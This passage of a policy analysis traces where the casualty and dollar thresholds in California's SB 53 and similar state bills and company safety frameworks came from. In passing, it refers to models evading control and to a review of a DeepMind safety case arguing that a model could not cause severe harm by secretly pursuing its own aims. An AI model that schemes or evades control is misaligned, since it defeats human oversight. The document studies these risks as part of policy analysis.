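Newsom's next two objections follow from that choice. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not consider where people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

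Newsom's last objection was about evidence. He would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase, but it seems to mean a study of what models can do and how fast that is changing. As examples of the right kind of work, he mentioned the federal AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks and his own agencies' studies of threats to California's infrastructure.

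Newsom's complaint about basic functions is only partly fair. A developer would have needed a safety protocol for any covered model, even one that people used only to summarize emails. But the bill banned a model's release only if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the harm figure was part of that test. The test was the part of SB 1047 based on actual risk, and Newsom didn't discuss it.

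He also accepted much of Wiener's case, agreeing that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He thought California might be right to act alone if Congress did nothing. This left room for another bill on the subject, which would need its own definition of catastrophe, but he did not suggest how much harm that definition should require.

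Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement that, according to the message, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". That is a reasonable summary, since covering small models would have widened the bill and exempting basic functions would have narrowed it. Raising the dollar figure from $500 million to $1 billion does neither. A small model that could cause $2 billion of damage would still be outside the law, and a large model would still be covered even when summarizing emails.

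### What the experts advised

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers would help the state produce the missing trajectory analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li, of Stanford, led the resulting Joint California Policy Working Group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released the final version on 17 June.

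The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any particular bill and gives no number of casualties or sum of money that would make a harm catastrophic. The only large losses it mentions are historical, such as the tobacco companies' settlement payments of at least $200 billion over 25 years.

Bommasani and colleagues separate risks with established evidence, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, from risks with "unclear but growing evidence", such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts expect large-scale harm from the second group within months, while others think it is decades away. Because of this disagreement, the report recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk. Committee staff later used this advice to introduce SB 53's definition.

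SB 53's definition falls almost entirely in the second group. A scam that takes $2,000 from each of a million people does $2 billion of damage, but it may not qualify as a single incident, and it counts only if a model acts without meaningful oversight or evades control.

The report's section on what had changed since the veto comes closest to Newsom's trajectory analysis. It relies largely on the companies' own findings. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Such evidence helps justify the weapons pathway, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many people an attack would hurt.

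### Thresholds for whom?

The working group also wrote at length about thresholds, which Bommasani and colleagues define as rules that compare some quantity with a set value to decide which "entities" receive more scrutiny, rather than to set a harm figure. They describe four kinds of threshold.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Example from another field | The report's view |
|---|---|---|---|
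| The developer | Number of employees | Firms with at most 10 employees are exempt from some workplace injury records | Generally undesirable |
| The cost of the model | Computing power used in training | Some factories need a permit if they can emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year | Computing power should not be used alone, and works best as a first filter |
| The model's abilities | Scores on tests of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, but it is unclear which tests to trust |
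| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | EU rules for very large online platforms start at 45 million monthly users | Promising, but developers may lack the data |

All four types of threshold in the report classify developers or models. Even "impact" refers to how widely people use a model and for what, rather than the damage from one disaster. The report mentions SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold but not its $500 million damage figure.

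The report recommends choosing a threshold that fits the law's purpose, then checking when the quantity can be measured, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The report doesn't apply these checks to a harm figure. A harm figure would do badly on the first check because developers can't measure the harm before they release a model, the problem the Future of Life Institute had raised about SB 1047. It would do better after a disaster, when hospitals and insurers can supply numbers. On this reasoning, a harm figure is a poor way to decide which companies a law covers, and SB 53 doesn't use it for that.

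The expert report also recommand regular updates, both to the values of thresholds and to the quantities they measure. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments from a legal research group, agrees and gives training compute thresholds as an example of ones that may become obsolete. SB 53 follows this advice for its definitions of models and developers, but not for its harm figures.

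Both sides in the SB 53 debate took the advice to be about which developers the law should cover. The Secure AI Project cited it to defend a power to update the definition of "large developer", in a letter quoted in the California Legislature (2025) floor analysis. The CalChamber coalition cited it against the $500 million revenue threshold, in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The coalition's objection has some support in the report, which warns that small companies can build risky models and names the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

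The report comes closer to addressing the size of harms in its chapter on incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with "a tightly defined set of harms", because reporting systems in other fields have sometimes collected so many minor reports that the important ones were hard to find. The state could then widen the criteria as it learned more. The report doesn't propose a minimum number of injuries or a minimum loss, though its advice could be used to argue for one. Under SB 53, a single injury is enough to make some incidents reportable.

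Several of the same people later wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Its summary gives examples of choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. None of the examples is about how much harm counts as catastrophic.

### Did the veto raise the dollar figure?

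The timing is consistent with Wiener raising the figure in response to the veto. SB 1047's damage threshold was still $500 million when Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53's was $1 billion by 27 February 2025. Wiener also had a motive, since he needed the signature of the governor who had just vetoed SB 1047, and a higher threshold makes a bill look more modest. The change from "mass casualties" to more than 100 people may also have raised the casualty threshold, if a court would have read "mass casualties" as a lower number.

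Doubling the dollar figure was a strange way to meet Newsom's objections, if that was Wiener's aim. It would have spared companies very little, since the February bill put no safety duties on them. Other concessions were larger, especially dropping the ban on releasing dangerous models. Newsom had also criticized the selection of models by computing power, but he signed SB 53 even though it still selects them that way.

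Bores's January 2025 draft of the RAISE Act is an even bigger problem for the theory, because it already included the $1 billion figure. Newsom has no power over New York bills, so Bores did not need to please him. If Wiener's figures came from that draft or a common source, the $1 billion doesn't need a Californian explanation.

The veto could still have had an indirect effect. Bores said he changed his bill in response to criticism of SB 1047, and the veto was the most prominent criticism. He may have thought $500 million was too low for a bill that had to get past the same opponents. But he didn't say so in the published interview, and the veto message would not have given him that idea.

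The expert report came too late to be the cause, as even its draft followed the February bill. Wiener might have spoken to members of the group earlier, but their final report does not discuss the question. The figures were also unchanged in the expanded bill of early July 2025, which MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes.

The veto is very likely why Wiener wrote a new bill with a new definition, but it probably doesn't explain the $1 billion figure. Someone in the governor's office may have privately asked for a higher one, but there is no public evidence of this.

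### The governor's office and the final amendments

The evidence that Newsom's office helped shape the final version of SB 53 is much stronger. Wiener and Encode's Adam Billen told the September 2025 hearing that the administration had taken part in the talks. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*, Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, attributed the changes to discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He added that Anthropic gave technical help and that Wiener held talks with the trade group TechNet.

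It is not known who asked for which change. Wiener told the newspaper on 17 September, less than a week after the final votes, that he could not recall many of the details. When the reporter asked his staff who had made individual edits, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions".

The cut from 100 people to 50 was among the Assembly privacy committee's July amendments. The San Francisco Public Press article wrongly dates it to the amendments of 5 September, which the governor's office helped negotiate.

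The same article points to a more likely source. It quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired that committee, questioning Wiener about the figure at a hearing. She said that they were both Jewish and believed every life was sacred, then added, "I don't know where you'd get a hundred? That seems like a lot," and suggested they continue the conversation.

The article doesn't date the hearing. It can't have been the 11 September hearing, since the CalMatters transcript has no such exchange and the figure was already 50. It could have been the committee's 16 July hearing, but her staff had printed the lower figure before that began. She may have been commenting on the bill as it then stood, with the change already agreed, or she may have raised the matter at an earlier hearing. Either way, the chair of the committee that adopted the cut thought 100 was too high, which explains the cut better than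 the later talks with the administration do.

Her argument supports lowering the figure, but not to 50 in particular, because if every life is sacred, even one death is too many. Mebust's answer was even less specific. He told the San Francisco Public Press that officials had to make AI companies understand the consequences of large-scale events, and recalled, "We had to pick a number." This is the closest that Wiener's office came to explaining the casualty figure in public. It suggests that the drafters cared more about having a definite number than about which number it was, though they may have made a calculation that Mebust didn't mention.

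The governor's office may well have influenced what counts toward the figures. The 5 September text excluded share values, limited the harm to a single incident and treated cyberattacks more narrowly. But the people in those talks did not change the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, though the administration had a chance to seek a higher casualty figure.

Describing the talks in the CalMatters transcript, Billen also mentions new disclosure duties for frontier developers below the revenue threshold. These duties address the veto more directly than any change to the harm figures, because Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored dangerous models outside the largest and most expensive group. They address his complaint only in part, since most of the law still doesn't apply to a smaller company until it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

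## Figures used in company policies, official scales and other bills

Wiener's communications director said drafters "had to pick a number", and they could have borrowed one. By early 2025, AI companies had put casualty and dollar figures in their safety policies, governments had severity scales for planning, and legislators in other states were writing similar bills. A text can only be a source for a bill if it is older, though, and matching round numbers are weak evidence of borrowing, because two drafters could easily settle on 100 people and $1 billion independently. Shared odd wording is much stronger evidence.

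### Company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September 2023, almost five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. It covers "catastrophic risks", such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates OpenAI's first framework to 18 December 2023. That version also used hundreds of billions of dollars for economic damage, but it described the harm to people only as the death or severe harm of "many individuals".

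Both policies are old enough to have influenced SB 1047, but neither can be the source of its $500 million figure. "Hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, which is 400 times as much. The drafters might have borrowed the form of the definition, in which harm qualifies by reaching either a certain number of people or a certain sum of money. Anthropic's policy also covered only harm that "wouldn't have occurred without" the model, which is close to SB 1047's first causal test. But neither similarity is distinctive enough to show copying.

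The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53 already had its first figures by then, so the framework could only have influenced the later cut from 100 people to 50, and it would have been an argument for raising the number instead.

Unlike California's committee staff, OpenAI gave a reason for the size of its figures. It said in a footnote that it chose "a high bar" so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. This explains why the figures are high, but not why OpenAI chose thousands of people rather than hundreds or tens of thousands. The reason also suits a company deciding where to assign its researchers better than it suits a law, because a company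 can still work on smaller harms, while a law's duties may not extend to harms below the figure.

### An Illinois bill with the same definition

An Illinois bill, HB 3506, is a much closer match. Representative Daniel Didech filed it on 7 February 2025 (Illinois General Assembly, *HB3506*, 2025), 20 days before SB 53 first included figures. The table compares the bill's text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, with the first full versions of the California and New York bills.

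| | Illinois HB 3506, 7 February | SB 53, 27 February | RAISE Act, 5 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | "Critical risk" | "Critical risk" | "Critical harm" |
| Casualty figure | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | 100 or more killed or seriously injured |
| Dollar figure | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
| What the money measures | "Damage to rights in money or property" | The same | "Damages to rights in money or property" |
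| Harm pathways | Weapons, cyberattacks, crimes by a model, evading control | The same four | Weapons, crimes by a model |

The Illinois and California definitions are nearly identical. The main difference is that the risk must be "foreseeable and non-trivial" in Illinois and "foreseeable and material" in California.

The Illinois bill and SB 53 also make the same mistake in defining an employee: both use a phrase left over from SB 1047, "critical harm from covered models", without defining its terms. Two drafters could both have picked 100 people by chance, but they are very unlikely to have left the same undefined terms in the same place.

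So either SB 53's drafter copied the Illinois bill or both drafters worked from the same unpublished text. The second looks more likely, because bills with this definition appeared in three states within four weeks, and an advocacy group working in several states would have had good reason to circulate a draft. The New York bill is related to the other two. It shares the phrase about rights in money, and the Illinois bill has the same "substantially easier or more likely" rule for harm done by another person as an early version of the New York bill.

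This weakens the idea that California took the figure of 100 from New York. Bores's draft is still the earliest known use of the pair, because a reporter saw it in January, but the Illinois text is closer to California's on almost every comparable point.

The company xAI used the same pair of figures that week. Its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated 10 February, concentrates on requests to its Grok models that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The Illinois bill, which Didech had filed three days earlier, uses the same phrase. For harm to people, xAI counted only deaths, and only those from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, so it did not copy the bill's definition unchanged. But coincidence is not a good explanation for such similar wording.

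One possible link is the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated Action Fund sponsored SB 1047. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, and its researchers helped create several of the tests xAI's draft proposes to use. This would explain how the same words reached a company and a legislature at about the same time, but it is only a guess, since neither document names who suggested the figures.

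The Illinois bill is better evidence of where SB 53's figures came from than of why anyone chose them. Its findings mention weapons of mass destruction and harm by models acting with little human intervention, but give no reason for the figures of 100 people or $1 billion. The bill would nevertheless have required developers to publish "justifications" for the thresholds at which they considered a critical risk intolerable. A committee approved it by 7 votes to 4 on 20 March, and on 11 April the House sent it back to the Rules Committee, where it stalled.

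### The British scale for severe harm

The official scale that best matches the bills' figures is used by the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on protecting important sites and infrastructure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the scale's "severe" level as a single incident that causes an economic impact in the billions of pounds, 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

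The lower end of that range, 101 deaths, is also where "more than 100" begins. The economic levels are similar. But the British scale counts the dead separately from other casualties, while SB 53 counts the dead and the seriously injured together. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 90 would have exceeded California's first casualty figure but fallen far short of the British one.

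The severe level also covers a tenfold range, and any scale that rises by factors of ten is likely to have a boundary at 100. The only other resemblance between SB 53's wording and the NPSA's is the limit to a single incident, which the bill did not have in February 2025. The match at 100 is most likely a coincidence, and it disappeared when California lowered its figure to 50.

### How fifty people and $1 billion spread

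In mid-2025 the usual casualty figure in these bills was still 100. That July, the Carnegie Endowment compared the California, New York and Michigan bills and gave the incident-reporting trigger in the first two as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and ‘critical harm’ measures in Lansing* (2025) reports the Michigan threshold as 100 people or $100 million, so that bill's dollar figure may have been lower, though journalists have got these sums wrong before.

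In October 2025, after Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* compared California's definition with New York's, which still set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. New York adopted California's definition in March 2026, and Illinois then did the same.

Illinois's new law, SB 315, applies to the largest models and treats a harm as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, according to Pluribus News (2026). Lawmakers passed it although the Trump administration had warned states to wait for a national framework. IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line* reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

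Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market, which would make their rules a national standard in practice. (The same article gives the dollar figure as $1 million, which would make a fairly ordinary office fire big enough to count.)

Three Illinois bills used different figures. HB 3506, which used more than 100 people, was still pending in January 2026, when it gained a co-sponsor. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* used California's figure of 50. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, returned to New York's old wording and defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage.

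SB 3444 used the figure for the opposite purpose, to mark where a developer's protection from liability starts. According to the summary in BillTrack50 (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If a careless developer had published both and its model caused an attack that seriously injured 100 people, the bill would shield it, but if the attack injured 99, the victims could still sue under the ordinary rules. Lowering the figure to 50 would help developers, whereas in the other bills it would widen their duties. SB 3444 was still in committee in May 2026.

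xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, still used the figure of 100 deaths, although California's SB 53 had moved to 50 a month earlier. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect, quotes the law's definition, which uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

OpenAI now has two sets of figures. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, includes risks of "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property damage or losses from one incident. This omits serious injuries, a common mistake, although the word "includes" means OpenAI may still count them. The company keeps its *Preparedness Framework* for its own purposes and notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

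OpenAI's own definition requires at least 40 times as many people as SB 53's and at least 200 times as much money, if "thousands" and "hundreds" mean two or more. Despite SB 53's lower figures, the compliance document sets the same warning level for biological and chemical weapons as the document with OpenAI's own definition. Both describe it, in practically the same words, as the point where a model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. The level above it, where a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, is also the same.

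A cynical reading is that OpenAI changed the definition and nothing else. But the company may also have had no practical way to write a separate test for 50 deaths because, as the Future of Life Institute had pointed out about SB 1047, tests of a model can hardly show how much harm would follow. If other developers work the same way, lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 probably changed very few test results.

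### Should the law use a number like this?

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that SB 53's two figures leave a gap for harms of "moderate but real severity". Its example is a cyber breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm, but injures nobody physically and does little damage to property. Such a breach would fall below both figures. The paper also criticizes the single-incident rule because it prevents anyone from adding up many small harms, such as the sexual deepfakes made with xAI's Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour.

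The gap is real, but it is partly deliberate. California's committee staff had reassured members that only dire situations would count. SB 53 also requires reports of some incidents that injure a single person, but an ordinary data breach like the one in the example is not one of them. Other laws on privacy and consumer protection would have to deal with it.

Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on computer failures at financial firms. Its rules use several measures, including whether an incident affects more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, or costs more than €100,000. These numbers are as round as California's, but a bank can count its affected clients within a day or so, while the casualties and property damage from a large attack may stay in dispute for years.

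Even so, Gomez and colleagues accept that SB 53's figures give "clear trigger points". They are more critical of the EU's AI Act, which requires reports of "serious harm to a person's health" but gives developers no way to measure how serious the harm must be. The best defence of a round number is that a company, a regulator and a court can all read "more than 50 people" the same way, even if they then argue over which injuries are serious. A more exact figure, such as 77 people, would wrongly suggest that someone had calculated it.

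Google DeepMind, by contrast, left the level of severe harm unspecified. Its researchers argued that a harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash, is not severe in their sense, that human extinction clearly is, and that society should decide about everything in between. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review of DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers could not assess the argument without knowing how much harm counted as severe.

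So they set their own level at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They based it on only two sources, the British scale and the RAISE Act, and started at 100 deaths even though they correctly gave the Act's figure as 50. They also pointed out that ordinary failures can do damage on this scale. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, caused by a faulty software update, cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, just short of SB 1047's figure.

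If society should decide, as DeepMind's researchers argued, a state legislature is a reasonable body to do it, and three have now adopted the same numbers. But legislators' decisions carry more weight when they have discussed the question, and there was hardly any public discussion of these figures.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the most direct complaint about missing reasons. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, they write that AI companies have set their danger thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". The criticism applies at least as well to the states' figures, which the paper instead uses as a benchmark for judging the companies.

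Their calculation for cyberattacks takes the $1 billion figure as given. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then compares the total with and without AI. On their assumptions, making a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview available to the public would add about $68 billion of expected damage a year. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them. The access limit is proportional to the benchmark, so with SB 1047's $500 million it would be about 0.74 percent.

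Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose many of the inputs themselves for illustration, and that $68 billion is a yearly total while SB 53's $1 billion applies to one incident. Nearly three-quarters of their total comes from common crimes such as phishing, which almost never cost $1 billion in a single incident. SB 53 also uses $1 billion to identify the disasters that developers must write about, whereas the comparison treats it as a limit on acceptable yearly damage.

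### Dollars per person

The casualty and dollar figures can be checked against each other. Dividing $1 billion by 100 people gives $10 million per person, and dividing it by 50 gives $20 million. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure between these, $13 million for each death prevented. Economists call this a "value of a statistical life", and it is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

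The first version of SB 53 works out to $10 million, a little below the official value, and the signed law works out to $20 million, a little above it, so neither looks absurd.

The comparison gets worse when injuries are included, because SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, while the Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as serious at 10.5 percent of a death, or about $1.4 million. The table applies these values to the smallest number of casualties that would exceed each figure.

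| Casualties | If all die | If all are seriously injured and survive |
|---|---|---|
| 101, under SB 53's first figure | $1.3 billion | About $140 million |
| 51, under the signed law | About $660 million | About $70 million |

Under the first version, the casualty threshold matched the $1 billion property threshold in official value if roughly three-quarters of the 101 casualties died. Under the signed law, the two can't match, because even if all 51 people died, the official value of their lives would be well below $1 billion. The law therefore treats harm to people as catastrophic sooner than property damage of the same official value, and much sooner if most of the victims survive. Many people would think that right. A city can rebuild a warehouse, and a state doesn't have to define a catastrophe with a formula meant for deciding whether to install crash barriers.

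This should not be read as the drafters' reasoning. Dividing $1 billion by the official value gives about 77 people, a number that no version of any of these bills used. The drafters also did not need an exchange rate between lives and money, because either figure is enough on its own. The implied value doubled in July 2025 only because the casualty figure fell while the dollar figure stayed the same. In their work on biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues count casualties directly because the exchange rate is so open to dispute.

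Other documents give very different dollar figures per person. OpenAI's definition works out at about $100 million if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. Michigan's bill works out at $1 million, if the press report is right. If the drafters had used the same method of valuing lives, their figures would not differ by a factor of 100.
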